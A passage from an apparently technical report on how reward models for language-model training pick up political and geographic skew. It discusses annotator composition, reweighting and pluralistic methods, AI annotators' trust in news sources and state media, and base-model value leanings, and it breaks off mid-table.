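Suppose annotators prefer an academic tone in answers about health and homework, and one side of a political debate usually writes in that tone. Answers from that side will then score higher, even if no annotator compared two political answers. Most of this gap should disappear when pairs are matched for style, so it wouldn't count as political skew as defined earlier, though it would still affect training. Some features are much harder to match, because terms like "undocumented immigrant" and "illegal alien" are part of the positions they usually go with.

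The weights can even override a unanimous judgment. For example, a reward model might score answers only by how formal they are. In 95 of 100 pairs the formal answer wins, and in the other five, all about comforting a friend, every annotator prefers the informal one. The best single weight is ln(95 / 5), or +2.94, so the model gets all five wrong. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that reward models with many features can fail in the same way when the score is a weighted sum. Large networks are more able to treat subjects differently, but a handful of examples provides little training signal for doing so.

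Experiments show that reward models rely on such features. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while changing as little else as possible. They compared the choices of four reward models with those of human judges on 100 pairs per feature.

On average, the reward models' choices favored more of a feature (a correlation of +0.36, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one), while human choices weakly favored less (−0.12). The models' choices differed from the human majority's in about 39 percent of all cases, and in more than half of cases for jargon and for vagueness. They matched most often on lists, where both favored having more.

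The training data was much less lopsided than the models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the original annotators had chosen it 54.4 percent of the time, and when only one contained a list, they had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify these small imbalances. But the human judges in the experiment were new recruits from the United States and Britain, so part of the gap between the models and the judges could come from differences between the judges and the original annotators. The study didn't test political features, and it is an open question whether a 54 percent tilt towards one party's vocabulary would grow in the same way.

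Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct this by adding training pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. This lowered the rate of disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, with almost no loss on a general test of reward models. But it overcorrected on lists and flattery, where disagreement rose. A developer who added pairs in which the left-leaning answer always loses would run the same risk, and would find it harder to tell when the correction had gone far enough.

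### Reward scores where people disagree

Most preference datasets have too few labels per answer to show whether people agree about it. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts such as "Write a metaphor about time". They checked how closely six reward models' scores followed the average human rating.

The correlation was modest even on the full set, averaging 0.33. It fell to 0.29 on the 120 answers with the most varied ratings, 0.18 on the top 60, and −0.07 on the top 30. The reward models also did worse when Jiang and colleagues removed the answers with unusually high or low ratings, leaving those that people considered about equally good.

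These results are weaker than they look. When Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement by the share of annotators outside the largest group, the correlation didn't fall, and was 0.38 on the top 30 answers. Average ratings also tend to bunch in the middle when people disagree, which lowers the correlation even if the reward model is no worse. Thirty answers is also a small sample.

Still, by most of the measures, the annotators' average opinion explains less of the score when an answer is contested. Surface features or the base model's leanings could then have more influence. The prompts were mostly requests for creative writing and advice, so a similar study of political answers would be useful.

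### Reweighting the labels

If the developer knows each annotator's group, the simplest correction is to give more weight to labels from under-represented groups. In the first example, each label from group A would get a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and each label from group B a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The pooled rate would then be 45 percent and the gap −0.20, the same as with an even sample. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) describes a version that repeats the labels of under-represented annotators until the dataset matches the population.

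Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. A thousand labels with these weights give about as much precision as 640 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also assumes that the few members of group B in the sample resemble the rest of their group. If all of them speak English and went to university, the weights give more influence to the opinions of English-speaking graduates.

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) borrowed a method from citizens' assemblies. They drew a panel of 145 people from PRISM's participants that matched American adults on seven traits, including age, education and religion. They trained one set of models on only the panel's preferences, and a second set on everyone's preferences, weighting each person by their chance of being drawn. Giving more labels didn't increase a person's total weight, so a few prolific annotators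 couldn't dominate.

Sana and colleagues judged the models by 75 principles that a representative American panel had produced. The models trained on the drawn panel ranked first, and the models trained on weighted judgments did better than those trained on everyone equally. The test was American too, so the result shows that reweighting can move a model towards a chosen population but gives little evidence about whether that population was the right one. Political affiliation wasn't among the seven traits, so a panel could meet every quota and still lean left.

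Reweighting also cannot remove a bias that all the groups share. In the signature experiment, a method that gives more weight to whichever group the model serves worst removed only 4 to 18 percent of the shift. Ferrara and colleagues' own method, which estimates the annotators' bias as a separate number and keeps it out of the model's preferences, removed 81 to 95 percent. With real annotators who favoured long answers, it removed about half of the added length.

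The method works only if someone names the attribute in advance and a program can recognize it. This is easy for names and length but much harder for political leaning. By default, the method also returns the model to its starting point, including any skew the base model already had.

### Separate rewards for separate groups

A developer can also fit a separate reward model for each group instead of pooling. In the worked example, group A's model would have a gap of +0.85 and group B's a gap of −1.39. Each model would describe its group accurately but have fewer labels to learn from.

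*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on a design that needs less compute, in which several small scoring layers share one large network and together cover the main ways that annotators differ. A voting rule then combines the individual preferences. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats each group's preferences as a separate goal and looks for policies that can't be improved for one group without becoming worse for another.

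These methods are harder to use when nobody recorded which group each annotator belongs to. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) presents a way to train for different types of annotator without that information. When Ferrara and colleagues tried the method on their three simulated classes of 20 annotators, it assigned 54 to 58 of the 60 to one type.

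Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test for countries in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*. They used the PRISM data to build separate reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. Each started as a general reward model, which they call the global model, and was then trained on one country's preferences.

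Their method first drops most of the pairs that the global model already ranks the same way as the country's annotators, since these add little information about the country. It then gives less weight to the remaining pairs the more strongly the global model disagrees with the annotators. Oh and colleagues reason that a very strong disagreement is more likely to be an error or an extreme view than a real cultural difference. At the standard setting, a pair gets a weight of 0.37 if the global model scores the rejected answer 1 point higher, and 0.05 if it scores it 3 points higher.

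The table shows how often the reward models predicted the choices of new participants, averaged over the seven countries.

| Training | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Global model only | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| All of the country's pairs, equally weighted | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 61.8% |

The full method helped the smaller, older OpenAssistant model but left Tülu 3 slightly worse than it was with no country training. On survey questions, the average match with national opinion across four countries rose from 83 to 90 on a 100-point scale. The four were countries where Oh and colleagues had already seen the method work well, yet Australia's score still fell slightly.

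Oh and colleagues also looked at just the pairs on which a country's participants disagreed with the global model. The tuned OpenAssistant models agreed with the country's participants on 29 percent of these pairs. The researchers don't treat a higher percentage as necessarily better, because a model can overfit to unusual preferences. But if the global model has a geographic skew, the weighting helps preserve that skew, because the pairs that contradict the global model most strongly count least. The data was entirely in English, including for Mexico and Israel, and a national average can hide large differences within a country.

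### Someone still has to choose the weights

All of these corrections need a target, which can't be determined from the labels. Suppose groups A and B in the first example are the populations of two countries. If each country counts equally, the gap is −0.20. If country B has four times as many people and every person counts equally, the gap is −0.85. If 80 percent of the chatbot's users live in country A and the developer weights by users, the gap is +0.41. Each choice is reasonably defensible, but the third gives a different answer the higher score than the first two do.

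Ferrara and colleagues call the corresponding choice in their method "a normative decision" and recommend involving the people it affects. Sana and colleagues chose American adults as their target population and decided which seven traits to match. Training separate reward models postpones the choice, but a developer with one chatbot must eventually combine them or decide which one to use for each user.

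The objection applies just as much to leaving the data alone. Without explicit weights, each group's influence on the reward model still depends on who signed up and how many pairs they labelled. Choosing the weights openly at least lets other people see and dispute them.

Some researchers would rather change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues discuss Nash learning from human feedback, which drops the single score and looks for a policy whose answers no rival policy can beat in a majority of comparisons. This better handles cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But when one answer beats every other by majority vote, the unregularized version always gives that answer, so if people split 60/40 between two answers, the 40% never get the one they prefer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes giving each group influence in proportion to its size, but the developer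 must still decide whether to count annotators, users, citizens of one country or everyone.

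## How encyclopedias, news and institutional reports shape what counts as a good answer

An annotator comparing two answers about a foreign election usually can't judge them from memory. Suppose one answer calls the election broadly fair, and the other says the government jailed opponents and controlled television coverage. The annotator searches the web, finds a democracy index that rates the country not free, and marks the second answer as better. If annotators do this often enough, the reward model gives higher scores to answers that agree with such indices, although it never receives the indices themselves.

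The developer may want this, because the index may be right. But the choice of reference source then affects the reward, whoever the annotator is. Sources can also affect the reward through ready-made datasets of checked facts, and through AI annotators, which favour some kinds of source over others.

### What annotators check answers against

An instruction to reward truthful answers, like the one OpenAI gave its annotators, doesn't specify which sources to check. Sometimes a company gives annotators a list. In July 2025 Business Insider obtained a spreadsheet belonging to Surge AI, a data-labelling company whose gig workers were helping to fine-tune Anthropic's models. According to the extract in beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*, workers could use sites such as Bloomberg, Harvard University and the New England Journal of Medicine, but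 not others, including the New York Times and Reddit. Anthropic said that Surge AI had made the list without its involvement.

All five of these sources are American, but the list doesn't divide them along obvious political lines. The bans may have been made out of legal caution, since the New York Times and Reddit had both sued AI companies over the use of their content. It's unclear whether the workers used the sites to compare answers or to write them. Still, a contractor was apparently deciding which institutions counted as good sources, and the developer says it didn't know about it.

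Annotators without a list of sources presumably use whatever a search engine shows them. For questions about elections, that will often be one of three well-known indices, published by Freedom House in Washington, the Economist Intelligence Unit in London and the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg. Annotators in Manila and Ohio may therefore give the same label because they consulted the same index. However, a publisher's location is a poor guide to who made the judgments. V-Dem, for example, collects ratings from thousands of experts, many of them from the countries they rate.

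### Datasets that treat a reference work as the truth

Developers can also skip the looking up and use facts that someone has already checked. For FEVER, a fact-checking dataset from 2018, annotators wrote about 185,000 claims based on sentences in Wikipedia. Other annotators then marked each claim as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or impossible to settle from it. A developer can turn this into preference data by treating supported claims as chosen answers and refuted claims as rejected ones. (The section on tests of political skew reports what happened when researchers trained reward models on facts.)

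This works well for a film's release date but is harder to defend for disputed territory. The BorderLines benchmark, for example, contains 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and counts a model's English answer as factual if it agrees with Wikipedia. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) used it to test four chat models that looked up documents before answering. Using Wikipedia as the source raised the factuality score in seven of eight settings, while using state media lowered it in eight of sixteen settings and raised it in two.

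Li and colleagues conclude that state media makes answers less factual. That may well be true, but the test is partly circular, because a model given Wikipedia text should match Wikipedia more often. A reward model trained on these labels would likewise learn to treat Wikipedia's position on Crimea as correct. Many people would agree with that position, but the dataset provides no independent reason to accept it.

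Ratings of whole news outlets could have a similar effect if, for instance, a developer used them to decide which articles annotators may rely on. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades outlets on accuracy and political leaning, and describes the site's point of view as US-centric. The site judges an outlet's leaning on 16 policy areas, including gun rights and voter ID, and a newspaper in Nairobi may have no recognisable position on either.

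In a test of how well language models could reproduce the ratings, Llama 3 70B was given only each outlet's name. It matched the accuracy rating 56.5 percent of the time, slightly less than if it had always answered "high", and the political rating 87 percent of the time. An AI annotator that discounts a claim because of the outlet's name may therefore be responding more to the outlet's politics than to its record of accuracy.

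Mujahid and colleagues got better results by asking GPT-3.5 a series of questions about each outlet and training a classifier on its replies. The classifier scored 81 percent on outlets' factual accuracy and over 93 percent on their political leaning. It erred more often on obscure outlets and on outlets outside the United States. The researchers examined popularity and country separately, so part of the difference between countries could be due to how well known the outlets are.

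### Which sources language models favour

Two 2026 studies looked more closely at preferences among sources, but they tested chat models rather than reward models. Developers use chat models of this kind as AI annotators.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 chat models 7,440 pairs of conflicting records about invented entities such as people, buildings and companies. The records in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between them. The sources were also invented, so the models couldn't rely on what they had learned about real ones.

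The researchers measured the probability that a model would choose each record in a pair, first without sources and then with them. If a model gave record A a probability of 50 percent without sources, and 62 percent when A came from a civil registry and B from a social media user, its preference for the registry would be 12 percentage points. They showed every pair in both orders because models often favour whichever option comes first or last.

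All 13 models favoured a record with a source over one without. In their combined ranking, government agencies came first and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. They also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

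This ranking no longer held when a claim appeared twice. Schuster and colleagues paired one government record with a conflicting social media claim and repeated the social media claim in different ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference | Which source the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the record | 34 points | Social media |
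| One user, with the same record shown twice | 30 points | Social media |
| Two users, named together above one record | 6 points | Government |

Seeing the same text again changed the models' choices, even when it came from a single user, and adding a second user made little difference. Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore repetition helped, but in most cases did not restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning one small model and instructing it to consider credibility reduced the effect by up to 79 percent.

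If an AI annotator searches the web, this could favor the sources that are reprinted most. A report that an international news agency sells to dozens of papers would appear many times in the search results, and a correction from a national statistics office perhaps once. This is extrapolated from prompts with at most three short tables, and a real search tool might remove duplicates. But large Western news agencies, or a large state broadcaster, could influence the annotator more in this way without being more reliable.

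The study can't establish whether models favour sources from particular countries, because all the places in it were fictional. The newspaper names followed 59 patterns, such as "The [place] Herald", taken from American papers listed by Media Bias/Fact Check. The personal names came from American records, and everything was in English. However, most models slightly favoured a newspaper from the same place as the subject of the record over one from elsewhere. If this held for real countries, it would counteract a preference for foreign coverage.

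### Real outlets from three regions

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 chat models using the names of real news outlets, 20 each from the United States, Europe and China. The models read two versions of the same news story under different outlet names and chose which one better met journalistic standards. The versions had equivalent content and the study controlled for their order, so a model with no preference among outlets would choose each outlet about half the time. In a second test, the models compared the outlets by name alone.

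The table shows the standard deviation of the outlets' win rates, in percentage points, for seven of the models. Zero would mean that every outlet won equally often. The highest possible value for 60 outlets is about 29, which would require each outlet to beat every outlet ranked below it.

| Model | Names only | Names with stories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.1 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 28.5 | 17.8 |
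| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.7 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 28.8 | 14.3 |
| Phi-4 | 28.2 | 13.6 |
| Mistral Nemo | 28.1 | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 7.2 | 0.6 |

Six of these models ranked the outlets almost as strictly as possible when given only the outlet names. The preferences weakened but mostly persisted when the models had a story to read. The last model in the table and Llama 3.1 8B share a base model, so later training can evidently change such preferences greatly.

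These figures measure only the strength of the preferences. The spread would be the same whether the Chinese outlets came first, came last or were scattered through the ranking, so it is evidence that the outlet's name matters, but not that models favour Western outlets.

Khan and colleagues found a bias against right-leaning outlets when they tested models on American political news. For each of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that groups left, centre and right-leaning coverage of the same event, models chose one of three articles. Most of the larger models chose right-leaning articles less often when they could see the source. When the researchers swapped the labels, models chose articles from right-leaning outlets more often if they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models to ignore preconceptions about outlets had little effect, and sometimes strengthened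 the preference for the left and centre.

The cause of these rankings is unclear. Khan and colleagues counted how often outlets' names appeared in the same document as the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of web text. Fox News appeared with the phrase often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it less often and ranked high. Familiarity may still play some part. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80 percent of comparisons under its ordinary name, but only 53 percent under its handle on X. A careful newspaper in a small country might be at a similar disadvantage if its name appears rarely in the training text.

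This would matter most for answers that name their sources. If one answer credits a casualty figure to the BBC and another credits the same figure to Xinhua, an AI annotator could rate the first higher solely because of the source, and a reward model trained on its labels could learn to do the same.

### How much a citation is worth to a reward model

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested seven reward models with their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench. They took pairs of answers that people had already compared and added citations or other appeals to authority to the worse answer without improving its content. Their illustrative example credits the false claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9 to a made-up book, *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy*. They then counted how often a reward model that had originally scored the better answer higher switched to the worse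 one.

Zhou and colleagues tested nine biases in seven reward models. Authority was the weakest, or tied for weakest, in six of them, and it caused the models to switch in 3.5 to 12.4 percent of cases, compared with 20.4 to 50.2 percent for attractive formatting. The range for authority was wider among chat models acting as judges, from 3.1 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 28.2 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Prometheus 7B, a model fine-tuned for judging, switched in 62.5 percent of cases.

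So citations don't seem to sway reward models easily. This is only slightly reassuring, for two reasons. First, the benchmark tests whether citing an authority affects the score, and a reward model could give no bonus for fake books while still scoring answers that cite the World Bank above those that cite the African Union. Second, the benchmark uses pairs in which one answer is clearly better. Two competent answers about a trade dispute may start with almost equal scores, so a bonus too small to lift a wrong answer above a right one could still decide which of them scores higher.

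Zhou and colleagues reduced the biases by training on extra wrong answers that contained the misleading cues. For a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, the overall rate of switching fell from 31.2 to 9.3 percent. But the retrained model was right on 77.2 percent of the original pairs and on 83.7 percent after the researchers added the cues, so it seems to have learned to treat some of the cues as signs of a bad answer. The figures combine all nine biases, so they don't show whether citations are among those cues. If they are, the reward model could penalize answers that properly cite an election commission or a census.

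### State media in the web text

If models learn which sources to prefer partly from web text, the mix of news outlets in that text matters. That mix is less Western than one might expect. Li and colleagues found 118 million state media articles from 136 countries in FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages for training language models. They separated outlets whose content the government controls from those with editorial independence, such as the BBC. Controlled outlets supplied 39 percent of the English-language state media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025.

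The increase is small as a share of all English pages. Controlled outlets rose from about 0.14 percent of pages in 2013 to 0.18 percent in 2025, while independent outlets fell from 0.22 to 0.01 percent, and state media as a whole fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after mid-2024 to publishers blocking web crawlers, which independent outlets did far more often. When a public broadcaster protects its articles this way, a larger share of the remaining state media comes from governments that are happy to have their articles copied.

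The "controlled" group also includes Western outlets. In 2025, the monitoring project that produces the classification moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, into this group, and Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classification to every year. The agency's outlets account for about 9.2 million English pages, compared with 8.3 million for all of Russia's state media. With the 2022 classification, the controlled share still rises from 33 to 82 percent.

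State media supplies a large share of the available pages in some smaller languages, including 17.8 percent in Uyghur and 7.8 percent in Belarusian. More than half of these state media pages come from controlled outlets. An AI annotator working in Uyghur might therefore judge the reliability of sources quite differently from one working in English, though Li and colleagues didn't test this.

In an experiment on disputed territories that varied the documents' country of origin, giving models a country's state media moved their answers towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest for English-language articles, which governments mostly aim at foreign readers.

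That experiment changed the text given to a finished model. In their separate studies, Li, Schuster, Khan, Zhou and their colleagues didn't train reward models on labels that annotators had checked against different countries' sources. The national origin of reference works could plausibly skew a reward, but these experiments didn't test this.

### When trust in an institution becomes skew

A reward model can favour reliable institutions without being skewed. This report counts a preference as skew only when the answers are equally accurate, and an answer that agrees with a careful election observer is more likely to be accurate than one that agrees with an anonymous post. A reward model that gave both the same score would be worse at rating answers. The preference can also depend on the subject. In another of Khan and colleagues' tests, models choosing papers for a reading list favoured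 the New England Journal of Medicine in 96 percent of comparisons when the papers were about medicine, but in only 19 percent when they were about computer vision.

Schuster and colleagues think that trust in institutions is generally good, but also that interest groups can capture an institution and that people on the margins of society are sometimes more credible than the official account. This matters in practice because of the ranking they found. An AI annotator that ranks government agencies above newspapers would tend to accept an electoral commission's turnout figure over an independent paper's report of stuffed ballot boxes. In a country where the government runs the commission, that preference favours the government, which is roughly the opposite of a Western tilt.

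Trust does produce skew when sources cover countries unequally. Suppose annotators compare a specific, accurate criticism of a government with a vague answer that commits to nothing. They choose the criticism 80 percent of the time when they can confirm it and 40 percent of the time when they can't. For a heavily covered country they can confirm 90 percent of such criticisms, so the specific answer wins this share of comparisons:

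0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76

The reward gap is ln(0.76 / 0.24), or 1.15. For a country with little coverage, annotators can confirm only half of the criticisms, so the specific answer wins 60 percent of comparisons and the gap is 0.41. Every criticism is accurate, so the difference between the two gaps is geographic skew, even though no source made a mistake and no annotator was prejudiced. A chat model trained on these scores would tend to be more specific about the first country and vaguer about the second.

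Unequal standards would have a similar effect. An index might count a ban on a political party as a serious violation in one country and as an ordinary security measure in another. A difference in the overall ratings wouldn't prove that the standards were unequal, because one country may really be less free. Someone would have to compare how the index treated similar events in both countries.

Adding sources from more countries can reduce geographic skew, but it may also make answers less accurate. When Li and colleagues let models search the state media of every country that claimed a territory, the answers were more consistent across languages than when each language drew on one country's media. They also agreed least with Wikipedia. Whether that is a loss of accuracy or the removal of a skew depends on how much one trusts Wikipedia on borders, and for some territories it could be both.

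## Whether the skew comes from the base model or from later training

A reward model starts as a copy of a language model, so it already represents people, parties and countries in particular ways before preference training. For answers that resemble the training pairs, the preference labels largely determine the score. For other answers, the score depends on how the network relates them to the answers in those pairs, and much of that comes from the original language model. Two developers starting from different language models could therefore train on the same preference data and get reward models that score the same answer about land reform in Bolivia differently.

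A reward model starts as a copy of another model, which has usually been through some post-training already. The reward model can therefore inherit leanings from web text, from that earlier post-training, or from both.

### Ten reward models and one question

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models from RewardBench, a public benchmark. Six came from Meta's Llama 3 family and four from Google's Gemma 2.

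Exhaustive token search uses prompts that call for a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the answer. (A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a short word.) This ranks the whole vocabulary from best to worst without sampling.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), by largely the same group, introduced the method. It found that a Gemma-based reward model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although one developer had trained both on the same preference data. The choice of starting model accounted for about 27 percent of the variance in how differently the reward models ranked tokens.

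For the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Scoring the whole vocabulary with all 54 would have taken too much computing, so they scored only words from two dictionaries built for psychological research. One covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "ability"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family").

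Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher as answers to "the best thing" than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for "the worst thing", as expected if the scores reflect a preference and not just a tendency to score certain words highly. The two groups' averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the results are normally distributed, a randomly chosen Llama result would show a stronger agency preference than a randomly chosen Gemma result about 61 percent of the time.

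Both Gemma-based and Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger for Gemma-based models. They averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The second dictionary covers the five "moral foundations", moral intuitions that psychologists use to compare people and groups. As answers to "the best thing", Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, whichever group ranked the words higher as the best thing also ranked them higher as the worst thing, which makes it harder to interpret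 those differences as differences in values.

These categories are all values, not party positions or countries. Moral foundations are known to be linked to American politics, where liberals emphasise care and fairness and conservatives give relatively more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity. But the Llama-based models combined fairness with authority, and the Gemma-based models combined care with loyalty and sanctity, so neither group matches the liberal or conservative pattern. A high score for "freedom" doesn't show whether an answer defending gun ownership would outscore one defending abortion rights, since defenders of both use the word.

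### Calculating a reward from two language models

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same difference in the language models themselves by comparing the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to agency and communion nouns as answers. The Llama model ranked agency nouns higher, while the Gemma model ranked communion nouns higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt was about "the worst thing". This held for both the instruction-tuned and base versions, so the difference existed before post-training.

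They also described the difference between the two models as a reward. Given a language model before and after it trained against a reward, one can work backwards to the reward that would have made the second model the best possible result:

r(x, y) = β × log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)) + c(x)

Here π₁(y|x) and π₂(y|x) are the probabilities that the first and second models give answer y to prompt x. β is the strength of the penalty in the training objective, and c(x) is a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect reward gaps. Direct preference optimization uses this formula with the starting model as the first model and the policy as the second. Christian and colleagues applied it to Gemma and Llama, although neither was trained from the other, so the "implicit reward" describes how the two models differ.

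Suppose, with invented numbers, that Gemma answers "Freedom" 10 percent of the time and "Love" 30 percent, while Llama answers "Freedom" 30 percent of the time and "Love" 10 percent. With β set to 1, the implicit reward for turning Gemma into Llama is ln(0.3 / 0.1) = +1.10 for "Freedom" and ln(0.1 / 0.3) = −1.10 for "Love", a gap of 2.20.

The formula can give a high score to a token that neither model would ever produce. If one model gives a garbled token a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a billion, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. "Freedom" in the example then scores 0.2 × 1.10, or 0.22, and the garbled token scores almost nothing.

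To check this measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". All ten ranked at the top when they compared the copy with the original. When they compared the actual Gemma and Llama models, "Freedom" ranked first out of about 85,000 tokens and "Love" second to last. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with size. However, the 21 pairings all used the same prompt and covered only two model families.

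### How much preference data it takes to narrow the gap

Reward models on a public leaderboard differ in many ways besides their base models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and settings for both. They used either Skywork, which has about 77,000 pairs, or subsets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a larger collection called Unified Feedback.

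In the Skywork run, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed over roughly the first third of training. During that time, the Llama-based model began scoring words like "families" and "compromises" higher, while the Gemma-based model began scoring "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower. The rankings then settled, but some of the gap remained.

The amount of data mattered, but its source made little difference. Mitigating the difference between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models took roughly 100,000 pairs. OpenAI had at least about twice that many in 2022, so a large developer could obtain enough. However, two further results suggest that 100,000 isn't a general threshold.

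A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion words even more than the Gemma-based one did. Its gap with the others hadn't closed after about 100,000 pairs, and seemed to widen during training on Skywork. The other exception is a set of publicly released reward models that still showed a striking gap between Llama and Gemma after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had added a training term to preserve the network's ability to generate text, and this may also have preserved its leanings. Christian and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately.

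The experiment shows fairly convincingly that the starting model affects the scores, since nothing else differed between the runs. It gives less direct evidence about pretraining, because Meta and Google had already post-trained the two starting models. The evidence for a link to pretraining is that the base versions' word probabilities show a similar pattern. Training the reward models also changed only a small set of added parameters and left the original weights fixed. This is a common way to save computing, but it could help the starting model's leanings persist.

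Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a different method in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They used a psychological model of polite speech to track how language models trade off competing values during reinforcement learning. The models' values shifted most early in training, and the choice of base model and pretraining data had longer-lasting effects than the choice of feedback dataset or training method.

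For political skew, the number of pairs on political topics may matter more than the total. Few of the prompts in InstructGPT's reward data asked for opinions, and fewer still would have been political. Training on 200,000 pairs could overcome the starting model's bias toward abstract nouns but barely change its treatment of tax policy.

### Politics and stereotypes in the pretraining text

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to classify documents sampled from public training data as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Four collections of pretraining text had 1.7 to 2.6 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. In the post-training data for OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the ratio was 6.3 to 1 for example answers and 4.5 to 1 for preference pairs.

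When asked to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, the OLMo 3 base model already leaned in the same direction as the later versions. The statements were grouped into eight policy issues. The base model's stances on these issues correlated with those in its pretraining text at about 0.9, and the correlation rose only slightly after fine-tuning.

This fits the idea that political leanings begin in pretraining, but a correlation of 0.9 based on eight points is weaker evidence than it sounds. The four pretraining collections also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would match a collection it had never seen almost as well as its own. The post-training data leans the same way, so we can't tell from these figures which stage the leanings come from. As Ceron and colleagues say, the figures also don't establish that changing the data would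 change the model.

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), a study of opinions on US Supreme Court cases, found no significant correlation between an earlier OLMo model's leanings and its post-training data. This is weak evidence against post-training as a source of the skew, because the researchers found relevant example answers for only 15 of the 32 cases and relevant preference data for only 10.

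Stereotypes about nationalities are closer to geographic skew. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 versions of language models saved at different points in training. They recorded which sentence in a pair each model assigned a higher probability, such as one calling Italy full of lazy people or one calling it full of diligent people. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7 percent of pretraining. Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning changed the overall level very little. These figures combine stereotypes about nationality with others, including those about race, gender and religion.

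### Country preferences that appear after pretraining

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) found nearly the opposite for judgments about countries. The study compared each base model in seven families of open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with the chat model the same company made from it.

Their test describes a dispute between two countries and asks which one acted more justifiably. In one scenario, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down. The researchers filled each scenario with 28 pairs of countries and ran the test in English, French and Chinese. They swapped the order of the countries and the role of aggressor, and also asked which country acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should choose it for the first question and avoid it for the second. The main analysis kept the 31 of 79 scenarios that usually passed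 this check.

The results are in log-odds, where zero means no preference. Qwen 2.5 7B went from −0.15 as a base model, which is not significantly different from zero, to +2.91 as a chat model. These scores correspond to choosing China 46 percent and 95 percent of the time. The table gives the English results for the four Chinese-made families. The last column shows the chat model's results when it wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering.

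| Model and maker | Base model | Chat model | Chat model after reasoning |
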